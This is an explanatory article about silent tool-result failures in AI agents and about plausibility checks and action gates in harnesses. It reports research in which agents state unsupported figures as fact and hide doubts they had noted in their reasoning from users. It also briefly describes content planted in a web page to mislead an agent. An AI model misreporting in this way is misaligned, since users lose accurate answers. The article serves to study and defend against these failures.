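# Checking tool results in AI agents: plausibility checks and human review before acting

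## Tool results and how they can be wrong without an error

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. A tool can be almost any program, such as a database, a search engine, a flight-booking service or a second language model. Agents use many of these through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from others. Tools supply information that the model's training cannot, such as today's prices or a company's records, so an agent's answer is rarely better than the tool results it relies on.

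The model doesn't run tools itself. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes how the work is divided. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary code then carries out the request and adds the output to the conversation. This code is called the harness, and it also controls what the model sees. The output is called the tool result. Developers often build a harness from an agent framework, a software library or protocol made for the purpose.

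*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness appends each tool's output to the prompt (the whole text the model works from) and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool request.

Suppose a user wants to know how many vice presidents work at companies with 51 to 200 employees, and wants the figure emailed to a client. The model requests a people search, the harness sends the request, and a number comes back. The model then requests an email containing that number. Nothing in this basic loop tests the number, which also stays in the prompt. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and that earlier calls carry over into the next exchange with the user. A bad figure from the third call may therefore still affect the fortieth. Anthropic's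 article *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the way mistakes propagate and compound over many turns as one reason agents are hard to evaluate.

### Three questions about a result

Whether a tool call ran is the easiest thing to check about it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for connecting models to tools, provides two ways to report a failed call. A protocol error covers requests that the server could not process, for instance because no tool of that name exists. A tool execution error covers calls that reached the tool and failed there. The tool then returns a result with a field called `isError` set to true and an explanation in words. In the specification's example, the call fails because the departure date for a trip is in the past. The standard recommends passing such messages to the model, which can often correct the date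 and try again. Failures that come with an error message, an error code or a timeout are loud failures. They delay the agent but give it something to react to.

The same standard lets a developer attach an output schema to a tool, which is a machine-readable description of the fields in a result and the type of each. If a tool has a schema, the server's results must conform to it, and the receiving program should check that they do. But schemas are optional, and a result can match its schema and still be wrong. The specification's example is a weather tool whose results must contain a temperature and a humidity, both numbers, and a text description of conditions. A temperature of 22.5 degrees would pass, but so would 2,250 degrees, because the schema sets no limits, and so would an ordinary reading for the wrong city.

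The user cares whether the content is true and whether it answers what the agent asked. A result can be true without answering the question, as when a tool accurately counts something other than what the agent asked about. A silent failure is a result that looks successful but is wrong, incomplete or an answer to a different request. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) adds that nothing in the response marks it as a failure.

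Usually nobody has the right answer to compare a tool's result with, since an agent that had it would not have called the tool. The alternative is a plausibility check, which tests whether a result could be right. For example, a shop cannot have minus four kettles in stock, and a search limited to one city cannot find more people than the same search over the whole country. Some wrong results fail checks like these, but many pass.

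### Four calls to one people-search service

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four requests to a commercial people-search API, changing only how they wrote the job title and the company size. All four replies carried HTTP 200, the status code for success, and none contained an error message.

| Call | Records found | Company size as written | Job title as written |
|---|---|---|---|
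| 1 | 28,417 | `51,200` | `vp` |
| 2 | 0 | `51,200` | `vice_president` |
| 3 | 160,884 | `51-200` | `vp` |
| 4 | 160,884 | left out | `vp` |

The service writes ranges with a comma, so `51,200` means "from 51 to 200", and its term for a vice president is `vp`. Call 1 follows both conventions. Call 2 spells the title out, which the service does not recognise, so it returned zero records instead of an error. Read literally, that result means companies of this size have no vice presidents.

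In call 3, the range is written with a hyphen, as most people would write it, and call 4 gives no company size. Both return exactly 160,884 records, although a filter that the server applies should normally remove some. The totals would also match if every vice president in the database worked at a company of that size, but call 1 rules this out, because the same range in the service's own notation cuts the total to 28,417. So the server accepted `51-200`, discarded it and reported success. About 132,000 of the records that call 3 returned, or 82%, fall outside the requested range.

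Li and colleagues consider the discarded filter more dangerous than the unrecognised title, and this seems right. A zero looks odd to a careful reader. A large, tidy number does not, and an agent that made only call 3 would have no way to see the problem, because the evidence lies entirely in the comparison with the other calls. (Their measuring method, a three-call probe, is built on that comparison.)

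General knowledge would not have helped the agent choose the right word either. On another endpoint (an address that accepts requests) in the same study, the seniority terms the researchers found to work were `junior`, `senior` and `executive`, while `vp` returns zero.

### Ways a result goes wrong silently

The people search shows two kinds of silent failure. Several others come from the server, the software between the server and the model, another model, or sometimes an attacker.

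- The server ignores a filter. A search for human genes returns matches from every species, because the agent wrote `organism=human` where the database expects `human[orgn]` inside the search phrase.
- The server does not recognise a value and finds nothing. A search for staff in `human_resources` returns zero people, because the accepted term is `hr`.
- The server cuts a list short. An agent requests more records per page than the API allows, receives the maximum, and treats a partial list as the whole.
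- The data is stale. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, mention stock counts that turn negative because inventory updates arrive late.
- An error page arrives as content. The harness stores the text "HTTP Error 400" where the body of a document should be, and the model reads it as the document.
- A second model's report contains a false claim. A booking agent reports "Your flight has been booked", to use Anthropic's example, and the airline's database holds no reservation.
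- Somebody plants content to mislead. A seller hides a line in a product page stating that the competing product is under recall, and the agent's search tool returns it with the rest of the page.

Unlike the others, the last kind of error is intentional, and whoever causes it may adapt to any check a developer adds. For roughly this reason, *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) excludes hostile tools from its study of silent failures and covers only results that are inconsistent by accident. Most of the measurements below also concern accidents.

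*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a case in which a personal-assistant system in daily use reported error messages as news. Every night a job passed about 290 notes to a language model, which extracted signals from them, and a second step used a model to look for themes across the signals. One night a malformed character in a note broke the request, and the server returned an error. The job's logging code wrote that error to the same output channel that the next program read its data from, so the cache of signals filled up with bad-request messages. The model in the second step treated these messages as news and produced an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the system sent to the user in a routine digest. The most important structural fix was a single redirection operator that sent log messages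 to a separate channel.

A much longer-lasting problem in Wu's system was a backup to an external disk that failed for 60 days. During the investigation, the operating system denied several diagnostic tools access to the disk. The tools returned empty output, which Wu's system recorded as normal. As with the people search's zero, an empty result can mean that nothing is there or that the tool could not check. Unless the tool reports which, the agent receives the same output in both cases.

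One kind of wrong result is especially hard to classify because the tool works correctly. Li and colleagues tested a car-listing API whose documentation lists a vehicle's condition as "used or new". The API also accepts an undocumented value, `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars. When a task called for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in 23 of 23 attempts and got back 21 plausible listings of the wrong kind. The researchers call this a semantic downgrade, in which the model weakens the request to the closest option in the documentation. Comparing the result with the call won't reveal the problem, because the listings match the call but not what the user asked for.

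Silent failures also differ in how long they last. Zhu and colleagues sort tool failures by whether they come with an error and whether they go away. A corrupted reply may affect only one call. But a server that ignores a filter will normally ignore it every time, so an agent that repeats the call to check the result will get the same wrong number.

### How common silent failures are

Two studies from 2026 measured how often tools fail silently when a request contains a mistake. In both, the researchers deliberately made plausible mistakes and recorded what the API did, so the rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

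Li and colleagues first audited 2,501 published API descriptions without calling any of the APIs. The descriptions were written in OpenAPI, a standard machine-readable format, and contained 721,320 parameters, the fields that a caller fills in. Only 15.2% of the parameters have a declared constraint that software can check: a list of permitted values (7.5%), a pattern or format, or numeric limits. An automatic validator has nothing to enforce for the other 84.8%. Nearly three in ten parameters have no description, so a model must rely on the name alone.

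Many of that 85% of parameters, such as a person's name or a free search phrase, have no rule to declare. The more worrying parameters have a rule that the documentation states in prose but the schema leaves out, so a human reader could follow it but no program can enforce it. Few parameters have this gap. The audit found a vocabulary stated only in prose for 0.3% of parameters, a format for 1.6% and a numeric limit for 0.5%. But the average description in this collection has almost 300 parameters, and 40.1% of the descriptions contain at least one such gap.

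The researchers then tested live commercial APIs from 27 vendors. They took valid requests and altered them in ways a language model plausibly would, with a synonym, a change of case, a hyphen for a comma or a slightly wrong parameter name. They scored 219 altered calls, and in 47 of these the server understood the altered version anyway. The rest divide sharply by the form of the constraint:

| Where the constraint stood | Calls | Explicit error | Silent failure |
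|---|---|---|---|
| In the schema, machine-checkable | 111 | 111 | 0 |
| Only in prose | 61 | 17 | 44 |

The first row is weak evidence about how careful the vendors are. Every call went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' APIs through a single interface, and Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor. The row mostly shows that a validator can reject bad values when it has a list of permitted ones. The second row is more informative because its requests passed validation. In 72% of those cases, the result was wrong and no error was raised.

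All four authors are affiliated with Monid, which they declare as a competing interest. The finding that requests fail safely behind a validating layer favours Monid, which sells one. They point out that the results are unflattering to the vendors whose APIs Monid offers, and that the audit of public descriptions does not depend on Monid. They also report a lapse in the layer itself. When they sent an undeclared parameter through it to five endpoints, four ignored the parameter and returned normal results.

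The sample is probably the bigger limitation. It covers only read-only endpoints available through Monid at two cents a call or less. These are not a random sample of the APIs that agents use, so the 72% should not be generalized to all of them. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the researchers excluded 42 parameters for which even a valid value didn't change the result, and some of these may be filters that the server always discards.

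Dip and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without Monid. They tested 15 public research APIs, including large databases of genes, proteins, clinical trials and scientific papers. For each API, they compared an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with a plausible but wrong filter name. For at least one of the wrong names, ten of the 15 APIs returned HTTP 200 and exactly the same count as the unfiltered query.

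The researchers also tried two other mistakes. Three APIs silently ignored a valid filter when its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. Six of the 14 APIs they could test on page size returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. Altogether, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault. OpenAlex, Crossref and openFDA rejected all three kinds of mistake. Semantic Scholar rejected the misnamed filter, but its rate limits prevented the other two tests.

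The size of the error varies widely. ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, returned 2,921,148 records where the correct filter gives 4,225, about 691 times as many. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. The smaller error may well do more harm, because a count in the millions could make someone pause, while 18,185 looks plausible.

The same API can reject one kind of bad request and silently accept another. UniProtKB, a protein database, ignored a misnamed filter but rejected a bad value and an oversized page. ClinicalTrials.gov rejected the misnamed filter but shortened the oversized page without returning an error. A developer who has seen an API return a proper error for one mistake therefore can't assume it will do so for others.

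There is less evidence about ordinary traffic, where no mistakes are introduced deliberately. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran an automatic detector over 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.80% of them. The flagged responses included HTTP errors in replies marked as successful, and replies that lacked fields the tool normally returns. The researchers did not confirm that every flag was a real failure. The detector also checks for patterns seen in earlier good results, so it would usually miss a well-formed reply from a server that had ignored the request's filter. The 0.80% therefore includes an unknown number of false alarms and omits an unknown number of failures, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

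A low rate would still matter, because agents mostly pass wrong results on and other safeguards may not catch them. Wu recorded 22 silent incidents in eight weeks, in a system with more than 4,000 automated tests. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and Wu estimates that a person reading the finished output was the first to notice about 70% of them. The 70% figure is weak evidence of how well testing works in general, because it comes from one system with one operator and covers only incidents that the tests had already missed.

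## How often agents accept wrong results

Most of the studies below use fault injection to test what agents do with wrong results. A program between the agent and its tools lets most calls through but corrupts some of the replies. Because the researchers know the true reply, they can check whether the false one ends up in the agent's answer.

### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models a calculator that returned wrong answers. They generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and showed each one to the models with the calculator's output. For an equation whose answer was 25, the output might be 21 (a changed digit), 205 (a changed magnitude) or -25 (a changed sign).

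With the broken calculator, the models' accuracy on the equations fell up to 47% below their best score without a calculator. They tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. With the plainest prompt, GPT-3.5 got 23% of the equations right and GPT-4 got 76%.

Sun and colleagues then gave the models the easier task of accepting or rejecting outputs, half of which were correct. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of them correctly and GPT-4 judged 92% correctly. The larger models could reject most wrong outputs even for equations they had failed to solve. So a model may be able to recognise a bad result when that is its only task, but still use the result when its task is to answer a question.

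The models sometimes caught different errors than a person would. Whether they rejected a number depended more on how many of its characters had changed than on how far off it was, and rejections dropped sharply for answers above a million.

### Wrong answers from search, sub-agents and code

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement of this over-trust in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, testing 14 models with three tools. Their main measure is the adoption rate, which is how often an agent that received false content during a run included it in its final answer.

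A high adoption rate isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that looks up the current German chancellor should usually trust the search engine over its own memory, which may be out of date. The researchers therefore also report an override rate, which measures how often a model gives up a correct answer for the tool's false one. It is the adoption rate on only those questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

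The tools and the errors were as follows:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions, and a second model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. For the chancellor question, the plausible version named a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz. Another version gave the answer to a different question, "11".
- **Sub-agent.** Agents summarised documents by delegating each one to a second model, which returned five sentences and no source text. In the plausible version, one central claim was false. In the other, a false claim stood beside the true ones.
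- **Code executor.** Agents ran programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems, and the harness changed every number in the output. Plausible errors changed its size by a factor of at most two, and large errors by a factor of up to about a hundred. Half of the errors in each group also reversed the sign.

| Tool | Adoption, plausible error | Adoption, other error | Override, plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|
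| Web search | 68.0% | 12.6% (unrelated answer) | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 27.3% (added claim) | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 24.5% (large error) | 33.5% |

Agents accept implausible answers less often, but still more often than they should. About one run in eight ended with an unrelated answer like "11". When the search results contained an invented name or an absurd number, agents adopted it 36.9% of the time. The sub-agent row is not really a test of plausibility, because an added claim can be believable. It may score lower simply because a short summary has to leave something out.

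The search figures should also be read with some caution, because Yang and colleagues rewrote the results of every search. An agent that searched again got the same false answer, and a careful person might also have accepted it. But that doesn't explain every error. All 14 models can name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without a tool, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results.

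The results for code are harder to excuse because the models could do most of the arithmetic themselves. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided, yet adopted the wrong output on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Other models did much better, and Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the plausible errors. The 35.5% average combines a 56.3% adoption rate for plausible errors that kept the right sign with a 14.7% rate for those that reversed it. Ordinary numerical faults probably seldom reverse a sign, so 56.3% may be the better guide.

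In one comparison, six models adopted a wrong number from code output 40.2% of the time when it arrived through a tool call, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied it in a message. The two conditions also differed in which tools the models could use, so the way the number was presented may not fully explain the gap. With search results and summaries, the models adopted wrong results about as often from the user as from a tool.

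Larger models generally did better but still often accepted wrong results. Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. These figures are rough because each model answered each question only once. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

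Errors from several tools add up. On 54 tasks that required an agent to look up a fact and then calculate with it, six models averaged more than 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned corrupted results, the models averaged 26.2% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if a search did.

### Doubts that the user never sees

Yang and colleagues examined 25,659 final answers in which agents had adopted errors from search or code, and found that 4.2% warned that the result was doubtful. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate is 1.5%.

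The agents often showed signs of suspecting a problem. Most models made more tool calls when the results were corrupt, especially with code. Two Qwen models also provide their full reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. When these models adopted a plausible wrong output from code, the reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger. It contained the correct value 73.0% and 64.2% of the time, respectively. Even so, the smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 such answers, and the larger in 12 of 173.

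These percentages slightly overstate how often the models were suspicious, because the grader also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts. For the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, and often not even those. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of the comparable code runs. In the other runs, the model may have had no doubts, or the summaries may have left them out.

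### Noticing a failure

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, distinguished noticing a bad result from responding to it. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Some of the 1,920 trials had no fault. In the rest, a fault occurred once, and later tool calls worked normally.

Three of the four faults made the call fail visibly: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and an error rejecting a parameter as unknown. In the fourth, a silent fault, the call succeeded, but the harness changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. A language model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there was a fault.

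Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of loud failures and 58.8% of silent ones. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of their objections to silent failures were probably right only by chance.

Agents noticed all three loud faults at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though the faults call for different responses. An agent can repeat a call that timed out, for example, but must find a way around a missing tool. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result. A silent failure has no error message, so to notice it an agent has to compare the result with something else, such as the size of the tank that a fuel reading supposedly comes from.

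Kraishan also found that silent corruption had little effect on the state in which agents left the environment. That state matched a fault-free run's in 60.4% of trials with a corrupted result, against a baseline of 63.3% between two fault-free runs. This is not very reassuring, because the comparison covers only what the agent changed, such as files and bookings. It misses cases where an agent reads a wrong price and reports it to the user.

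### Partial data and confident wrong answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answers instead. They tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, under nine kinds of fault, in 2,100 faulted runs. The researchers sorted the outcomes into correct answers, honest failures (the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result) and fabrications (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact).

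"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these cases. In one, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The true total was $48,750. The agent hadn't invented its figure, but the user would have been as misled as if it had.

Between 5.5% and 25.9% of each agent's faulted runs ended in a fabrication. Overall competence was a poor guide to this. DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

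| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The 38.3% for partial data is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the reply had nothing to cut or distort (for example, when it was a single row), so the agent received it unchanged.

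These faults return different content, but they also affect different tools, and some go away if the agent tries again. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that varied only the payload, the content of the reply. The same call failed at the same point and equally persistently, across 27 tasks and all four agents. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply was a misleading partial result, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it was an explicit denial.

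This is good evidence that the content itself misleads agents, though not all of them equally. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fabricated almost as often with a denial (33%) as with partial data (37%).

When a fault didn't go away, agents that kept retrying fabricated less often. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that repeated it three or more times. The agents that retried more weren't more successful, since 82.2% of their runs ended in honest failure and only 10.9% ended correctly. Retrying itself probably didn't reduce fabrication. An agent retries because it has noticed an error, and after several more errors it has no data from which to build an answer.

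A partial reply gives the agent no such reason to retry. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the bad data on first contact and bases its answer on it. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call would have helped.

### Finding a way round a bad result

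Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, ToolMaze, contains 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and agents often had more than one way to reach the answer. Nine models attempted each task without faults, and with loud and silent faults that were either temporary or permanent. An agent counted as having recovered if it retried after a temporary fault, switched to an alternative tool, or stopped and reported the problem when no alternative remained.

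Even with a prompt warning of possible failures, agents recovered from silent faults 37 percentage points less often, on average, than from loud ones. The gap was widest for temporary faults, which repeating the call would have cleared. Agents recovered from 81% of the loud ones and about 28% of the silent ones. For permanent faults, they recovered from 38% of the loud ones and about 18% of the silent ones.

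Without the warning, some results were much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when nothing failed, 49% when a temporary fault raised an error, and under 6% when the fault raised no error. Many of these corruptions were fairly obvious, such as missing fields, physically impossible values, contradictions within a reply, and replies about something else entirely.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) of different sizes. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on tasks without faults, but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery. The trend is rough because it is based on only six models from several developers, but it gives little reason to expect that scale alone will fix the problem.

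Agents may not use correct data even when they have access to it. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) corrupted what tools reported about small data tables but left the tables intact. For example, a tool might report the correct highest revenue but attribute it to the wrong store. On 118 tasks with GPT, the success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points across three agent frameworks.

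Some agents checked a result and still gave the wrong answer. Tao and Yin found 101 such cases in 1,572 runs where the tool could also corrupt later results. In 78 of these cases, every relevant follow-up result was corrupt too, so the agent's check appeared to confirm the wrong result.

### Does reasoning help?

All these studies point to the same weakness, but their results differ on whether reasoning reduces it. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which deliberate at length before acting, with ordinary "instruct" models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about as often. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points.

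Yang and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen's final answers. Turning on thinking reduced adoption of plausible errors for both model sizes and all three tools. In the larger model, adoption fell from 75.7% to 57.7% for search and from 37.9% to 19.2% for code. The override rate for sub-agents rose slightly, though. Kaynar and colleagues also found that reasoning helped. When they made their agents act without first writing out their thoughts, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, and from 38% to 52% of runs with partial data.

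Much of this disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, but Yang and colleagues' reasoning traces show that a model can privately doubt a result and never mention it. The comparisons also differed. Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none, whereas Kraishan's instruct models were also told to work step by step. The evidence gives fair support for letting an agent think before it acts. It doesn't justify assuming that a dedicated reasoning model will be more vigilant, though three pairs of models are too few to settle the question.

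### How closely injected faults resemble real ones

The rates above describe how agents respond after they receive a wrong result, often a result designed to change their answer. They don't show how often users receive wrong answers in practice. Tao and Yin state that nobody has tested whether their findings apply to natural errors, and ToolMaze uses simulated tools that look up prepared replies.

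*ToolGate* (2026) found a lower rate for natural errors in agents that use tools to interpret images. When an agent had the right answer and a tool then gave a wrong output, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%), about half of Yang and colleagues' lowest average override rate for plausible errors. However, the agents could see the image themselves, and many of the natural errors may not have affected the question. The figure is also uncertain, because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed in 35% of the cases about whether the tool was right or whether the image was enough to tell.

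Real faults also seem to be omissions more often than false statements. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) confirmed 91 silent failures by hand in 15 scientific tools. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences, followed by faulty searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. The researchers tested for faults they suspected from the tools' documentation, so these counts don't give a failure rate. But they suggest that Kaynar and colleagues' partial data, which produced the most confident wrong answers, is a more realistic test than an invented chancellor. Singh and colleagues' agent behaved similarly with the real faults, generally telling the user about obvious failures but often not about lists that might have been cut short.

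A tool's output can lead an agent to give wrong answers even when it contains no false value for the agent to reject. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant in use at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its tools searched correctly, but the text they returned left out details such as the limits of the search or a cap on the number of results. The agent then gave users wrong or incomplete information. When Jeffries restored the missing details and changed nothing else, unsupported claims dropped substantially for three of the four kinds of omission.

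## Deciding which results to check, and how many false alarms to accept

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, so nobody can look closely at every result, and most don't need it. A wrong result does little harm if the agent never uses it, or if the user can easily reverse what the agent did with it. A developer should therefore start with the actions that are hard to reverse and work back to the results they depend on.

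### Starting from the actions

The first step is to list everything the agent can do and mark the actions that are costly or irreversible. The developer then traces which tool results each marked action relies on. For an agent that counts vice presidents and emails the figure to a client, the list might look like this:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Results it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Search for people | Nothing changes outside the agent | None |
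| Save a draft report | The user deletes the draft | The count |
| Email the client | Nobody can take the email back | The count and the client's address |

The search itself is harmless, but its result goes into the email, so the count is worth checking. If the agent only answers questions, its final answer also belongs on the list, because the user may act on it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a ranking of this kind in the company's coding agent. Tools that only read files run freely, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a model that can block them. *POLAR* (2026) ranks actions by reversibility alone and blocks any call with no acceptable way to undo it.

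The list of irreversible actions is probably short for most agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But these calls came from one provider, and almost half were for software engineering. Some reversible actions are also expensive to reverse.

Two actions of the same kind can need different amounts of checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but a mistake would do more harm in the second. The paper is about stored memories, but the same reasoning applies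 to tool results.

Wang and colleagues prove that, as a mistake gets more expensive, the best decision can change from going ahead to checking first, and then to declining without a check. Suppose, using invented figures, that the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a $1 check gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and not shipping costs $20. Their formulas then favour shipping unchecked if a misdelivery would cost less than about $51, and checking first if it would cost between $51 and about $1,540. Above that, the agent should decline without checking. A check is worth paying for only if its verdict could change what the agent does, and here even a confirmed address would still have a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which is too high for a very valuable parcel.

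Matching values are not enough to trace an action to its evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refunding a duplicate charge. If an agent reads that charge C1 was $49.99 and then refunds charge C2, it has no evidence about C2, even if the amounts are equal. The paper's benchmark therefore keeps a ledger that records which tool call each fact came from and what the fact describes.

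In tests of ten combinations of model and harness, agents were right in 78% to 98% of cases when they only had to judge whether a proposed action was justified. When they had to gather the evidence and then take a single action, they succeeded in only 31% to 61%. A common failure was acting before the evidence was complete. This is a good reason to keep the list of required evidence in the harness instead of relying on the agent to follow it.

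*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) shows what such a list can contain. For an email, the harness requires evidence that the recipient is trusted, that the user intended the text, and that the agent may attach the file. If the evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible, the harness asks a question before allowing it. The harness blocks any action that the evidence contradicts or for which a required source of evidence is missing. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a similar rule on agents whose users falsely accused them of mistakes. The rule held back destructive calls until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again, which cut over-correction by about 72%.

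### Checking on arrival or before an action

A harness can check a result when it arrives, or wait until the agent proposes an action that relies on it. Dip and colleagues check on arrival, as do Panthi and Abdelfattah. At that point the harness has both the request and the reply, and it can act before the model reads a bad value. This helps because agents often use a wrong value even after noticing a conflict.

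Early checks also limit how far errors spread. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain in which each step builds on the previous one. If each step has a 2% chance of adding an error and nothing is checked, their formula gives a 55% chance that the work is corrupt by the fortieth step. If every step catches 79.6% of the errors it inherits, the chance levels off at about 2.5%, however long the chain. These figures come from a simplified model, not measurements of real agents. The model assumes that an uncaught error always corrupts the next step, but a real agent may ignore a bad result or never need it.

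When results are checked on arrival, the harness has no information yet about how the agent will use them, so it must either check everything or predict which results will matter. A check before the action covers fewer results and can take the stakes into account, but it may come too late. If the people search wrongly returns zero, the agent may decide that there is nothing to send and never propose the email, so the check before sending never runs.

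A sensible compromise is to run quick checks on every result as it arrives and save slower ones, such as consulting a second source or asking a person, for results that a marked action relies on. This requires the harness to record where each value came from.

### What gates on actions catch

A gate examines a proposed action before it runs and either allows or blocks it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. The airline's tools didn't enforce its written policy. For example, the cancellation tool would cancel a reservation even if the policy didn't allow the customer to cancel it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong final state without any tool error.

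The researchers wrote four gates in ordinary code. Before a cancellation, one gate looks up the fare, the booking time, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. If the call breaks the policy, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with the gates, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat with new random seeds.

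Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The baggage gate was right only 2 of the 42 times it blocked one. Code applies a rule consistently even if the rule is wrong. In a retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules, gates brought no improvement.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested gates on shell commands, the typed instructions that an agent gives to a computer. The full gate caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Two of its checks were exact checks, which test a property that every valid command must have. They checked for correct syntax and whether the program exists, and caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from a third check, which compared the command's options with an incomplete list taken from the program's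 help text.

Althoubi's experiment on code edits is closer to the problem of wrong tool results. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but the file changes before the edit runs. When edits identified code by line number, a shift of one line made them overwrite the wrong code without an error in 99.1% of files. When edits instead quoted the code they were replacing, and the harness required a single exact match, none silently landed in the wrong place. The quoted code comes from the earlier tool result, so the harness can detect that the result is out of date.

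Still, a gate can pass a valid action that rests on a false value. Althoubi's gates test whether the computer can carry out an action as written, but not whether the action is right, as Althoubi states. Reddy and colleagues' gates compare the action with the database, which protects against false claims from users. In one task, a user gave false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while each setup without gates succeeded at most once. But if the database holds the wrong booking date, the agent and the gate will both rely on it.

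The same would happen with the email about vice presidents. A gate could confirm that the user asked for the email, that the address is correct and that the figure, 160,884, matches the number the search returned. It would then let the agent send the email to the client.

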